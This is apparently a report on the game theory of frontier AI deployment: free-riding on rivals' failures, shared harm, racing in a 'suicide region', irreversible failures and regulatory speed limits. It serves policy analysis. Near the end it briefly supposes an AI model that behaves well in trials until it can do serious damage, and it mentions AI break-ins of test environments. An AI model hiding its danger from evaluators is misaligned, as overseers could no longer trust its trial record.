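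In the example, suppose p is 40% and both developers are fully deployed. Each has an expected cost of $960 million. If B holds back for a week, it saves about $4 million. But if A responds by stopping for good, B will not want to deploy alone at so high a risk, and its expected cost rises to $1 billion. B would then lose $40 million, about ten times what it could save by holding back. A can carry out this threat without loss because it doesn't want to deploy alone either.

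Hörner and colleagues prove that threats of this kind can eliminate free-riding in several related models. For learning from breakdowns, they only conjecture the result in a 2021 version of their paper, although in 2016 Hörner and Skrzypacz had described it as established. The result also requires developers to notice and respond to each other's choices very quickly, which AI companies may not be able to do.

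There is some evidence that people don't coordinate this well. Hörner and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment by Hoelzemann and Klein in which a single success settled the question. Participants often took turns, and their behaviour didn't match the efficient equilibrium. This gives the free-riding prediction some support, but learning worked differently in the experiment than it does in the breakdowns case.

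Free-riding also depends on developers being able to return after waiting. Hörner and Skrzypacz point out that if holding back were irreversible, developers could reach the joint optimum in equilibrium, because nobody could stand aside and enter later. AI companies can usually postpone a release and still make it later, so they can wait and watch, as in the model.

### Where frontier AI strains the assumptions

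In 2016, Hörner and Skrzypacz knew of no model in which strategic interaction led to too much experimentation. This is only weak evidence that AI developers are too cautious, because most of the models they surveyed left out payoff externalities.

The model assumes that all systems are equally safe or unsafe, which is only partly realistic. If their risks are less correlated, both the temptation to wait and the encouragement effect are weaker. With no correlation, each developer would use the lone developer's cutoff of 30%. Two competitors would then deploy more at 25% than they do in the model, and less at 32%.

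The model also leaves out competition for customers. Holding back costs $100 million a year whether or not a rival has entered, and a developer that waits can enter later on the same terms. In practice, a rival's release could take customers and make waiting more expensive. If the cost of waiting doubled for both developers, they would deploy fully up to 35.7% instead of 19.2%. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a laboratory race in which unsafe development could persist even when participants faced substantial private risk, because their choices depended on what their rivals did.

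The assumption that everyone sees everything doesn't hold either, as the incidents of summer 2026 showed.

Perhaps the most doubtful assumption is that a failure hurts only the developer that caused it. That company bears the whole $4 billion loss, while its rivals receive a useful warning. If A's failure also hurt B, B would have a reason to care how much risk A takes, which it doesn't have in this model.

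Finally, the developers can learn from a failure only if they survive it. In the example, a company pays $4 billion, withdraws its system and carries on with its other business. Much of the case for experimenting at 25% or 30% depends on being able to withdraw. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, a disaster permanently ends both companies' profits, so neither can use what it learned.

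## How a harm that falls on every developer changes the result

Shared harm makes A's deployment a danger to B as well as a free experiment, and B can lose heavily without ever deploying anything.

### Adding shared harm to the model

Suppose each failure costs the developer that caused it h and each of its rivals e. The rest of Keller and Rady's model is unchanged, so holding back still costs s a year and everyone still withdraws after the first failure. The formulas below are this report's own calculations, not published results.

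Take the developers' joint interest first. If the systems are unsafe and all N developers deploy, the first failure arrives at a rate of Nλ. It costs them h + (N − 1)e between them, and each then gives up s a year for good, a loss worth s/r today. Because the failure lies in the future, discounting multiplies these costs by Nλ/(r + Nλ). The expected cost per developer is

p · [Nλ/(r + Nλ)] · [(h + (N − 1)e)/N + s/r].

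The developers gain by deploying together as long as this is less than s/r, the cost of holding back forever. The joint cutoff is therefore

(r + Nλ)s / [λ(r(h + (N − 1)e) + Ns)].

Now suppose that all of B's rivals are deployed and B is thinking of pausing for a short time. If the systems are unsafe, B is exposed to its own failures and to everyone else's until the first one happens. A failure at B would end that exposure, because all the developers would withdraw. After subtracting the profit B loses by withdrawing, the end of the exposure is worth

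G = [λ(h + (N − 1)e) − s] / (r + Nλ).

So a failure of its own costs B h but spares it G. B keeps deploying as long as λp(h − G), the expected net cost per year, is less than the profit s. Putting in the value of G, deployment by everyone is an equilibrium up to

(r + Nλ)s / [λ(rh + s + (N − 1)λ(h − e))].

When e is zero, the two formulas reduce to the baseline cutoffs, and when N is 1, both give the cutoff of a developer with no rivals. The table uses the earlier figures for two developers, with a loss of $4 billion for the one whose system fails.

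| Loss to the rival from each failure | Joint cutoff | Highest risk at which deployment by both is an equilibrium |
|---:|---:|---:|
| $0 | 41.7% | 19.2% |
| $1 billion | 35.7% | 22.7% |
| $2 billion | 31.3% | 27.8% |
| $2.33 billion | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| $3 billion | 27.8% | 35.7% |
| $4 billion | 25.0% | 50.0% |

As the shared harm grows, the developers have less to gain jointly from taking risks, yet each becomes more willing to deploy alongside the other. The two cutoffs are equal when

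e = (λh − s)/(λ + r),

which is about 23.3 in the units of the model, or $2.33 billion. Below that figure, full deployment stops too early for the developers' joint interest. Above it, full deployment can go too far.

A developer that unknowingly runs an unsafe system loses λh − s a year on average until something fails. A rival's failure warns it to stop, and that warning is worth (λh − s)/(λ + r). If the rival's failure harms the developer by less than this, the developer gains overall. At the switching point, the two amounts are equal, so each developer behaves as it would with no rivals and both cutoffs are 30%. The switching point is the same for any number of developers.

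The switching point also depends on how often unsafe systems fail. Suppose failures are ten times rarer and ten times more costly, so an unsafe system fails once every 50 years on average and costs its developer $40 billion. The expected loss per year is the same, but a warning now saves a developer from a failure that was probably decades away. The switching point is $5.8 billion, or 15% of the deployer's own loss, compared with 58% in the original example. So when failures are rare and severe, rivals need to suffer a much smaller fraction of the deployer's loss before the danger shifts from too little deployment to too much.

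### Why holding back stops helping

Waiting protects a developer from a rival's failure only if the harm falls on the rival alone. In the last row of the table, a failure costs B $4 billion whether the system was B's or A's. If A has deployed and the systems are unsafe, one will eventually fail, and B can only delay the failure by waiting. The first failure comes after five years on average if A deploys alone, and after two and a half if B also deploys. B gives up $100 million a year by waiting.

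At a risk of 25%, for example, pausing still saves B a net $100 million a year, as in the baseline. But the evidence B gives up by pausing is now worth $150 million a year to it instead of $70 million, because an early failure at B would also take A's unsafe system off the market. B therefore does better by staying deployed.

Adding developers makes the problem worse. If every failure costs every developer $4 billion, deployment by all is an equilibrium at risks up to 50% with two developers and 70% with three. With five, the formula gives a limit above 100%, so deployment by all can be an equilibrium however likely the systems are to be unsafe, even though the joint cutoff is only 22%. In the baseline, adding developers had the opposite effect and made free-riding worse.

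The result depends on every developer withdrawing after the first failure. In the two-year example at the start, A's failure harmed B as much as B's own would, yet B preferred to wait because both systems would fail within the year and B's release would add a second loss. The continuous model can also include a second failure. If there is a 10% chance that the second system fails before its developer can withdraw it, the limit for deployment by both falls from 50% to 34%. If the second system always fails too, the limit is 8.6%. A developer's restraint is therefore worth more when several systems can fail than when everyone withdraws after the first failure.

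### Two equilibria

Deployment by both is an equilibrium at 40%, but not the only one. The table gives the expected costs to A and B, in billions of dollars, when each failure costs both of them $4 billion. A developer that deploys stops after the first failure, and one that holds back never deploys.

| | B holds back | B deploys |
|---|---:|---:|
| A holds back | A 1.00, B 1.00 | A 2.07, B 1.33 |
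| A deploys | A 1.33, B 2.07 | A 1.60, B 1.60 |

If B holds back, A does better to hold back too, because holding back costs it $1 billion and deploying costs $1.33 billion. If B deploys, A does better to deploy, because deploying costs it $1.60 billion and holding back costs $2.07 billion. Both would prefer mutual restraint, but with these figures A should hold back only if it puts the chance that B will deploy below about 42%. Economists call this a coordination problem. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side would do better to deploy even if it were certain that the other would not.

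The developers can reach the joint cutoff of 25% in equilibrium. If both deploy only when the risk is 25% or lower, neither gains by deploying first above that level, and each prefers to deploy along with the other at or below it. The same reasoning supports any common cutoff between 25% and 50%, so the payoffs alone don't determine how much risk the developers take.

When the risk is between 25% and 30%, a developer holds back because its good results would bring in a rival. At 28%, a developer without rivals would deploy, because its expected cost would be $933 million, less than the $1 billion cost of holding back. But if A deploys and keeps a clean record, B will join once the risk falls to 25%. That prospect raises A's expected cost to $1.08 billion, so A holds back. This is the reverse of the encouragement effect, because B's deployment would do A more harm than good.

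### The "suicide region"

A model with a large prize for the winner leads to a bleaker conclusion. *The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025), an earlier version of the paper on strategic preemption introduced at the start, tries to explain why the United States and China are speeding up AI investment while acknowledging that it could end in catastrophe. Standard investment theory predicts that investors wait when uncertainty is high.

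In the model, two players can each deploy artificial general intelligence. The first to do so pays I and, if the system is safe, takes most of a prize worth V. The follower gets a share f of the prize and pays nothing. If the system is unsafe, each player loses D. With p as the probability that it is unsafe, the payoffs are

Leader: (1 − f)(1 − p)V − pD − I

Follower: f(1 − p)V − pD.

Each player wants to lead if the first payoff exceeds the second. The expected catastrophe, pD, appears in both, so it drops out of the comparison. Leading is better whenever

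V > I / [(1 − 2f)(1 − p)].

The size of the disaster has no effect on this threshold. It does affect whether leading is worth anything in itself, which requires

V > (I + pD) / [(1 − f)(1 − p)].

Tan calls the range of prizes between the two thresholds the "suicide region". In this range, each player rushes to deploy even though it expects to lose by doing so.

Suppose the prize is $100 billion, the investment is $10 billion, p is 20% and the winner takes everything. If a catastrophe costs each player $500 billion, the leader expects to lose $30 billion and the follower $100 billion. Leading is $70 billion better than following, however much a catastrophe costs each player. Players deploy at an expected loss when the prize is between $12.5 billion and $137.5 billion. If the harm to each player doubles to $1 trillion, the upper end of that range rises to $262.5 billion and the lower end doesn't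 change. This is why the paper concludes that a greater catastrophe widens the range.

Tan contrasts the AI race with nuclear deterrence. A country that refrains from a first strike avoids the war, so its payoff from waiting is about zero, and the threshold for attacking rises with the destruction that would follow. With the figures above, that threshold would be $137.5 billion instead of $12.5 billion. In the AI race, a developer that waits still suffers the harm because the other developer deploys anyway.

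### Where the cancellation breaks down

The argument depends mostly on that last clause, because the follower's payoff assumes that somebody else deploys an equally safe system at the same moment. If A's restraint would lead to nobody deploying, A should compare its expected loss of $30 billion with zero, and hold back. Leading yields a loss anywhere in the suicide region, by definition, so two players who could each count on the other to hold back would both do so, as in the two-by-two table above.

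But trust may not last. In Tan's model the prize changes over time, and if both players expect that leading will eventually become worthwhile, each has a reason to move slightly before the other. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier date, so restraint can break down until the players are racing at an expected loss. The table above leaves this out because, in the model behind it, nothing changes while the developers hold back and the first to deploy gains no lasting advantage. Fudenberg and Koh study when two firms can sustain restraint over time, which depends partly on what each can see of the other.

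The catastrophe also affects a developer's choice when holding back makes it less likely or merely delays it. In the extension of Keller and Rady's model, holding back delays it. If the loss from a failure doubles to $8 billion for both developers, the highest risk at which both deploy falls from 50% to 28%, and the joint cutoff falls from 25% to 14%. The range of risks in which deployment can be excessive shrinks from 25 percentage points to 14. The larger loss deters deployment because a developer that joins its rival makes the disaster come sooner.

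*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives an example in which one side's restraint makes catastrophe much less likely. Two countries are developing AI that would outperform human scientists in every field, and the follower is six months behind the leader. If both race, the probability of a catastrophe is 80%. If only the leader pauses for 12 months and continues its safety research, the probability is 29%, almost as low as the 27% when both pause. The leader's pause also slows the follower, which initially owes 81% of its progress to ideas that spread from the leader. For a player that would lose $500 billion in a catastrophe, reducing the probability from 80% to 29% would be worth $255 billion, more than the whole prize in the earlier example.

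These percentages come from an invented scenario and depend heavily on the assumption that the first country to finish also removes the danger from the other's programme. Without that assumption, even a mutual pause of 24 months leaves the risk at 79% instead of 7%. If the other player will finish a dangerous project whatever happens, Tan's account of the incentives is more accurate.

Even when restraint reduces the risk, racing may remain each side's best choice. Gan shows this in a simpler game, where the probability of catastrophe is 10% if neither country advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Surviving is worth 1 to each country, and strategic control is worth another 4, which they split equally unless only one advances. Racing costs 0.8 and pausing 0.2. The payoffs are then:

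| A country's choice | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pause | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Advance | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Each country advances whatever the other does, although both would be better off pausing. The outcome depends on how much a country values survival compared with control, and Gan says no evidence guides the choice of those two values. In the same formulas, if the value of survival is above 3, a country does better to pause when its rival advances. Pausing is better whatever the rival does once that value exceeds 8, which is twice the value of control.

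Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a similar conclusion about states that might race to build superintelligence. In their model, a state that races and wins causes a catastrophe 15% of the time, a figure based loosely on surveys of AI researchers. If a state pauses to make its system safe and still wins, there is no catastrophe. When two states are equally capable, the winner takes all and there is little technical uncertainty, a state that pauses has an 18% chance of beating one that races, so its pause lowers the total risk of catastrophe only from 15% to 12.3%.

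That is a small reduction, so the harm from a catastrophe has to be very large before it outweighs the value of a safe win. If the harm is less than about 1.6 times that value, both states race. If it is more than 8.9 times that value, each pauses even against a rival that races. Between those figures, each state pauses only if the other does, which Roussel and colleagues call the "Trust" world. Their paper had not been peer reviewed, and its exact thresholds depend on the assumed 15%, but the ratio of harm to the value of a safe win is the right quantity to argue about. A ratio of nine is not an extreme assumption if catastrophe means extinction, but it may be if catastrophe means a severe but temporary setback.

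Tan shows that the cancellation also fails when the systems are not equally safe. If a player believes its system is less likely to be unsafe than its rival's, leading brings it an extra benefit of D times the difference between the two probabilities. Suppose A puts its own risk at 20% and B's at 30%. If D is $500 billion, leading is worth an extra $50 billion to A, enough to make it deploy even if the prize were worth nothing. A larger potential catastrophe then speeds up the race. Tan attributes this reasoning to the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, who have all justified their place at the frontier partly by their own approach to safety.

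Under the same formula, the race can also slow. If A thinks B's risk is only 10%, leading brings a penalty of $50 billion, and A's threshold for deploying rises from $12.5 billion to $75 billion. Accurate and credible safety comparisons would therefore give the less careful developer a reason to let the other go first. But both may believe they are the more careful one, in which case both will rush.

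### Sharing the prize

Tan's first set of remedies works on the prize. Under a windfall clause, an advance commitment to share the gains from very successful AI, the follower would receive part of V even if it came second. The share needed to bring the leader's threshold up to the level a planner would choose for the two players together is

pD / (I + 2pD).

In the example this is 47.6%, so sharing has to be almost equal. The percentage also has to be larger when the possible catastrophe is larger.

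Such a clause could bring back the free-riding problem. At a share of 50%, the leader and the follower get the same benefit, but only the leader bears I. Each then prefers to follow, so nobody deploys, however valuable and safe the technology is. Tan accepts some excess caution, arguing that the gains from AI lost through delay are finite and recoverable, while the losses from global ruin are neither. That argument is weaker for ordinary product failures, where delay can harm the public more than the failure would.

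*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives some support for concentrating on the prize. It separates two reasons why AI companies might develop too fast: they compete for commercial leadership, and each ignores the danger that its speed creates for the others. In the calibrated example, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms scientists in every field. They would take 69 months under a common rule that maximized their joint payoff, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 4.1%.

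Removing the contest for leadership while leaving the shared danger in place closes more than 90% of that gap. The contest's share depends on which force is removed first, because each strengthens the other. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap, or 44% if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%. Gan also set the strength of the contest so that the companies would race at the assumed speed, which guaranteed a strong contest in the model. Shared harm still explains a substantial part of the gap. In this model, one company's restraint reduces the danger, but by much less than a rule that binds all three, because its rivals slow down only part of the way.

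Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question whether the prize is as large as racing models assume. They argue that the winner might not gain decisive superiority over the losers, and that cooperation would protect a country from a dominant rival at much lower risk than racing. If they are right, f is already well above zero, and it takes less to make the players wait than in Tan's winner-takes-all case.

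### Making the deployer pay

Tan's other remedy is a private liability that falls only on the player that deploys an unsafe system. Because the follower doesn't pay it, it doesn't cancel. In a winner-takes-all race, the liability has to be at least 2D to bring the leader's threshold up to the planner's. It must cover both players' losses in full, since the leader's own loss of D has no influence on the choice between leading and following. (The December 2025 draft gave a different formula, under which the necessary liability is zero when the winner takes everything. That can't be right, because with no liability the suicide region remains.)

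In the example, 2D is $1 trillion, and Tan concedes that no company or government could post collateral equal to twice the cost of global ruin. But the mechanism Tan proposes would require less. A developer would place money in escrow or in a catastrophe bond before deploying, and would forfeit it if it deployed without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything went wrong. The formula for 2D assumes that the developer pays only if the system proves unsafe, which happens 20% of the time. Because a developer that deployed without a certificate would be certain to lose its deposit, a deposit one-fifth the size, $200 billion, would have the same effect on its decision. A smaller deposit would still raise the threshold for deploying.

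Much smaller payments could be enough for failures that companies survive. In the extension of Keller and Rady's model, suppose that any failure costs each of two developers $4 billion. If the developer responsible had to pay its rival $1 billion, it would lose $5 billion and the rival $3 billion. Deployment by both would then be an equilibrium only up to 25%, which is the joint cutoff. The payment can be much smaller than in Tan's model because each developer's own deployment affects when the failure happens, which already gives it some reason to hold back.

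Tan doubts that a "warning shot", meaning a serious but survivable accident, would be enough to stop the race without changes like these. An accident that only persuades the players that a catastrophe would be worse than they had thought raises D, which cancels out of the threshold for leading. An accident can also raise p, which does affect that threshold. With a prize of $100 billion and an investment of $10 billion, the players would stop racing once they put the risk above 90%. An accident that raised their estimate from 20% to 60% would leave them racing, although it would end full deployment in the extension with two developers and fully shared harm.

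## When a failure cannot be undone

An accident can end a race only if developers can still act on it. In most of the examples so far, a developer that learned its system was unsafe could withdraw it, and the harm stopped. Real failures may differ from this in several ways:

- Withdrawal stops the harm. A developer shuts down a faulty online service, for example, and the damage ends there.
- Withdrawal is impossible, and the harm continues. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone with a copy can go on using it.
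- The harm appears late. The developer could withdraw the system, but by the time anyone sees the damage, rivals have released similar ones.
- The failure is terminal. It destroys everyone who could have used the lesson.

### What the evidence is worth

Choi and colleagues begin with a developer that has no rivals. In a version with two equal periods, a safe system earns the developer 1 per period, and an unsafe one costs it 10 when it fails. Let p be the probability that the system is unsafe. If the developer releases at once and can withdraw the system after a failure, its expected gain is 2(1 − p) − 10p, which is positive when p is below 1/6, or 16.7%. If it can't withdraw the system, the loss recurs in the second period, so the expected gain is 2(1 − p) − 20p and the cutoff falls to 1/11, or 9.1%.

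At a risk of 15%, for example, the developer expects to gain 0.2 if it can withdraw and to lose 1.3 if it can't. It learns the same thing in both cases, but it can act on what it learns only if it can withdraw. The difference of 1.5 is the value of the evidence, a 15% chance of avoiding a second loss of 10.

The same arithmetic extends to late and terminal failures. In the last row, the developer also loses the rest of its business, worth 100.

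| Kind of failure | Loss if the system is unsafe | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---:|---:|
| Withdrawal stops the harm | 10 | 16.7% |
| Withdrawal is impossible | 20 | 9.1% |
| Harm from both periods appears only afterwards | 20 | 9.1% |
| Terminal | 110 | 1.8% |

A late failure has the same cutoff as an irreversible one, because being able to withdraw doesn't help until there is evidence that the system is unsafe. A terminal failure happens only once because it leaves nothing more to lose, not because anyone has learned from it.

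Evidence that is useless to the developer that produced it can still be valuable to a rival. Suppose A and B have the same type of system, each bears only its own losses, and neither takes customers from the other. If a release can be withdrawn, B does better to wait for A's result when p is above 9.1%. If it can't, that threshold falls to 1/21, or 4.8%. Above 4.8%, waiting is also in their joint interest, since one irreversible release can settle the question for both. But A won't release first when p is above 9.1%, although a single release would raise their joint profit at any risk up to 3/23, or 13%. Between 9.1% and 13%, they are too cautious by the joint-profit benchmark.

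When harm takes time to appear, B has no reason to wait, because it learns nothing from watching A for a period without seeing a failure. At a risk of 8%, both developers release, and both systems are in use when the damage appears. At a risk of 15%, B should not release, but if it takes A's clean record as proof of safety, it releases anyway, and its expected loss is 0.65.

With a terminal failure, B can learn from A's mistake only if B survives it.

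Irreversibility also makes testing more valuable. In Choi and colleagues' model, the developer can spend the first period testing instead of releasing. If it can withdraw a bad release, a test that catches fewer than half of unsafe systems is never worth the delay. If it can't, even a test that catches 20% is worth waiting for when the risk is between 7.7% and 11.1%. With a test that catches 80%, the developer should release immediately only if the risk is below 11.1%, or below 5.3% if it can't withdraw the release.

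### When time alone brings the evidence

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) studies how fast an economy should adopt a technology like generative AI. In its model, a planner decides when each industry should switch from an old technology to a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new technology will turn out to have disastrous uses with probability p. If it does, the disaster strikes at a rate of λ a year. Each industry using the technology at that point has a probability η of being unable to switch back, in which case the damage there is permanent.

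Let Q be an industry's yearly output with the new technology and q its output with the old one. Output grows at rates G and g respectively, and the damage is d times Q a year. In the paper's numerical example, an industry should switch when

Q − q > pλη · [q/(r − g) + (d − 1)Q/(r − G)].

The left side is the extra output available now. The right side is the expected loss from being stuck, which is the old output given up plus the damage beyond the new technology's output.

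As years pass without a disaster, p falls and the right side shrinks. Industries where a disaster would do little damage should therefore switch first, and the others should follow as the danger looks less likely. Switching early adds risk but produces no extra information, because the number of industries using the technology doesn't affect how soon the disaster happens or how soon everyone learns of it.

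The example sets p at 20% and the average wait for a disaster, if one is coming, at 20 years. Half of the industries using the technology would be stuck, with damage of one to five times their output. The discount rate is 4%, and the old technology grows at 2% a year. The rule gives the following shares of industries that should have switched:

| Years since the technology appeared | New technology grows at 2.6% | New technology grows at 3.8% |
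|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 0% | under 1% |
| 20 | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 100% | 58% |

Adoption starts slowly and then accelerates. After the early years, a faster-growing technology is adopted more slowly than a slower-growing one, because its possible damage grows along with its capabilities and a few years' delay matters less when most of the benefits lie far in the future. This result reverses in industries where the damage would be smaller than the output.

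Companies would move much faster than the planner if they counted only part of the damage. In the paper's illustration, a company that would cause damage of four times its output counts only half of that damage. After 30 years, companies in 92% of industries would have switched to the 2.6% technology, while the planner would have switched only 29%. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest keeping the industries that could do the most harm from adopting the technology until the danger looks small enough.

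The 40-to-60-year range depends heavily on the example's assumptions. The two technologies start out equally productive, so waiting sacrifices no output at first. If the 2.6% technology started 50% ahead, every industry should have switched to it after about 29 years instead of 43. If a disaster took two years on average to strike, rather than 20, the figure would be under 12 years.

The assumption that matters most for AI developers is that learning doesn't depend on use. Acemoglu and Lensman defend it by arguing that people can recognize many misuses before a technology spreads widely, but they also say future work should consider learning from early adoption. Because releases provide no evidence in their model, no one can free-ride on a rival's release.

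### When deployment brings the evidence

Joshua Gans changes that assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024; journal version 2025). He is not Li Gan, the economist whose models of AI races came up earlier. In Joshua Gans's model, a planner chooses how widely to deploy AI in each of two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share deployed, so deploying half gives a 50% chance and deploying none gives no chance. Gans compares this "learning by doing" with "lab learning", in which researchers may discover the harm whether or not anyone has deployed AI.

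With the same payoffs as before, a gain of 1 per period if AI is safe and a loss of 10 if it isn't, the planner should deploy in the first period at the following levels of risk:

| Source of evidence | Deployment is reversible | Deployment is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| None | Fully up to 9.1% | Fully up to 9.1% |
| Deployment | Fully up to 16.7% | Fully up to 4.8%, partly up to 10.8% |
| A lab that finds half of harms | Fully up to 9.1% | Fully up to 6.3% |

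(Some formulas printed in the January 2024 draft don't follow from its own payoffs. The payoffs give the cutoffs in the table.)

Learning from deployment therefore favours faster deployment when the planner can reverse it. When the planner can't, the effect depends on how risky AI looks. If the risk, p, is between 4.8% and 10.8%, the best share to deploy is (1 − p)/(20p). At a risk of 8%, a planner who couldn't learn would deploy fully, but one who can learn should deploy only 58% and keep the rest out of danger until the evidence arrives. At 10%, a planner who couldn't learn would deploy nothing, but one who can should deploy 45% as an experiment. Learning in the lab never favours faster deployment, because the evidence arrives whether or not the planner deploys.

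Gans assumes that full deployment is certain to expose any harm within one period, which favours early deployment as much as Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption favours delay. If the chance of exposure were only 10%, and the damage otherwise went unnoticed, the reversible cutoff would fall from 16.7% to 9.5%, barely higher than with no evidence at all. The case for deploying quickly to learn is therefore strong for harms that show up quickly and weak for rare or hidden ones.

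Which assumption is closer to the truth depends on the danger. Gans argues that laboratory evidence works well for products such as drugs, whose effects carry over from trials to ordinary use, but less well when people change their behaviour in response to AI. A generative AI tool might make students less motivated at first but later give them new ways to learn, and a short trial would show only the first effect. Dangerous capabilities are better suited to lab tests, although the tests can do harm too, as they did in the break-ins of summer 2026.

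Gans also recommends supporting several different approaches to building AI, since an industry that discovers a harm late may have no alternative to switch to. If B's system closely resembles A's, A's failure is a better warning to B, but B is also less likely to have a safer design ready.

### How fast to gather evidence

In *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026), a company learns about the danger both by scaling up its technology and by letting time pass, and it can't scale back down. It may need both together, because a month of heavy use and five years of light use could each miss a side effect that would appear only after five years of heavy use. When harm is delayed like this, a larger release exposes more people before the evidence arrives, without making it arrive any sooner.

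The regulator doesn't know what the company has learned, and the company either bears too little of the harm or takes too much of the gain. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator's safest policy is to cap how far the company may have scaled up by each date, and to revise the cap as the regulator learns. Below the cap, the company faces no tax or penalty. The cap prevents the company from going too fast, and because the company is more willing to take risks than society is, if it chooses to go slower than the cap allows, that is good for society too.

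This is a good argument for the form of the rule, but it doesn't establish how high the cap should be. The model also has only one company. With several, a regulator would need to consider how much evidence each one's deployment gives the others, and might prefer to let one scale up ahead of the rest.

Time can also help by letting researchers make a system safer, not just find out whether it is safe. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, studies this for a permanent loss of human control over AI, a failure nobody could learn from. Gan considers a regulator that promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling and to delay development by no more than a year, so that a rival doesn't catch up. Gan asks when the regulator can keep both promises.

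Without further safety work, the final model's monthly risk in the scenario would be about 57 times the ceiling, so researchers would have to halve it 5.8 times to reach the ceiling. Each halving takes 2.9 months if the company devotes all its computing power to safety, so the work takes about 17 months. Development can last at most 30 months, so the promises are compatible only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as the scenario assumes.

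One plan is to do safety research first and then follow the original development schedule. Computing power quadruples each year in the scenario, so a company that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its computing power to keep to that schedule, rather than half, and can put the rest into safety. If safety research is just productive enough for this plan to work, the probability of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of service. These figures rest on judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured how quickly safety research reduces such a risk.

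A pause doesn't remove all the danger either. Gan distinguishes the risk of training a stronger model from the risk of running the current one, and the second risk continues as long as the model is in use. If the current model is the main danger, waiting for more evidence while it runs could be worse than replacing it with a safer one.

### Whether small failures prevent large ones

Some economists argue for finding problems early and on a small scale. *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024) calls for more small experiments that identify harms while the damage can still be limited. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) proposes that a regulator choose between immediate release and a restricted trial, then use the results of any trial to decide whether to allow public release. Both proposals depend on small trials revealing the large dangers.

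Small failures are useful warnings when they have the same cause as large ones and developers fix that cause. Suppose a system has 20 failures a year, and one in 1,000 is catastrophic. The risk of a catastrophe is then about 2% a year. If the developer's repairs prevent three-quarters of both mild and catastrophic failures, the system has five failures a year and the risk falls to about 0.5%. If the repairs prevent only mild failures, the public record can show the same drop to five failures a year while the risk stays at about 2%.

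A lack of small failures can be misleading too. Suppose that of 1,000 systems, 800 are safe, 150 are unsafe and have small failures within a year, and 50 are unsafe but give no warning before a terminal failure. If a developer's system goes a year without a small failure, the developer can rule out the 150, which leaves 50 unsafe systems among 850. The developer's estimate of the risk that its system is unsafe should fall from 20% to 5.9%.

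All of the remaining 5.9% risk is of terminal failure, so the relevant cutoff is the 1.8% from the earlier example, not the 16.7% for a failure that the developer can stop. The probability of a terminal failure has risen slightly, from 5% to 5.9%, because the clean year ruled out only the other dangers. Clean reports from four rivals with the same type of system wouldn't lower it, because this danger produces no small failures to report.

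*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) describes a related problem called "weak optimism". When harms are rare and extreme, such as a pandemic caused by biotechnology, each stretch without a disaster can make a company just optimistic enough to continue, even though a regulator with the same beliefs would stop. The paper shows that this can lead to arbitrarily bad results for society if the regulator relies on a tax that rises steadily with development. A hard limit on development prevents these results, because the company can't go further however optimistic it becomes.

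The absence of significant harm so far is reasonable evidence about common harms, but much weaker evidence about rare catastrophes. The June 2026 version of the paper on speed limits says that the 2023 call for a pause on training powerful AI now seems premature, because more powerful systems haven't caused significant harm and scaling them up has taught us a lot. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack seven weeks after that version appeared.

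The attack was a useful warning about weak test environments, which developers can now strengthen before more capable models arrive. But it is much weaker evidence about a model that behaves well until it has a chance to do serious damage. Such a model would produce a clean record in a small trial, so that record should not lower the developer's estimate of the danger at all.

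## How the advantage of going first competes with the value of waiting

Developers can spot some harms quickly and end them by withdrawing the system. In these cases, an early release produces useful evidence, and each developer would rather have its rival release first. But the developer that releases first may keep the customers. Choi and colleagues combine both incentives in one model and work out when each is stronger.

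### Two companies and two periods

Companies A and B each have a system that is unsafe with probability p. Each decides whether to release its system in the first period, without knowing what the other will do. If a company releases an unsafe system, the system always fails in that period, and the company then withdraws it. If a company waits, it tests its system in private, and the test catches an unsafe system with probability β. It also sees whether its rival's system failed, if the rival released one. It then decides whether to release its own system in the second period.

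In this example, a company that has the market to itself earns $100 million a period from a safe system. Two companies that enter together split the market equally. If A enters first and its system is safe, A keeps a share k = 70% of the market when B arrives. A failure costs $100 million, which the companies split if both have released. The two periods count equally. The systems' safety is perfectly correlated, so either both are safe or both are unsafe.

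With these figures, an untested release loses money on average in its first period if p is above 50%. Below 50%, both companies release immediately, which also maximizes their joint profit. The conflicts arise only above 50%, an implausibly high risk for a commercial product. The threshold is this high because the figures assume a low cost of failure. If a failure cost ten times a period's profit, the same conflicts would arise at risks of about 10% to 15%.

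In units of $100 million, the expected profits over both periods are:

- 1 − 1.5p each if both release early;
- 1.7 − 2.7p for A and 0.3(1 − p) for B if only A does;
- ½(1 − p) − ½p(1 − β²) each if neither does.

In the last formula, 1 − β² is the chance that at least one of the two tests misses the danger and lets an unsafe system reach the market in the second period.

### What a company gains by going early

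If B is going to wait, A's gain from releasing early is

(1 − p) − pL + (1 − p)(k − ½) + ½pL(1 − β²),

where L is the cost of a failure as a multiple of one period's profit. The terms before k are the average result of the first period, which is a loss in all the examples below. The term with k is the extra market share that A keeps in the second period if the systems are safe. The last term is the value of the evidence to A, because an early release exposes a danger that the tests might have missed. Choi and colleagues call the total the preemption incentive.

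If B is going to release, A's gain from releasing too is

½[(1 − p) − pL] + (1 − p)(k − ½).

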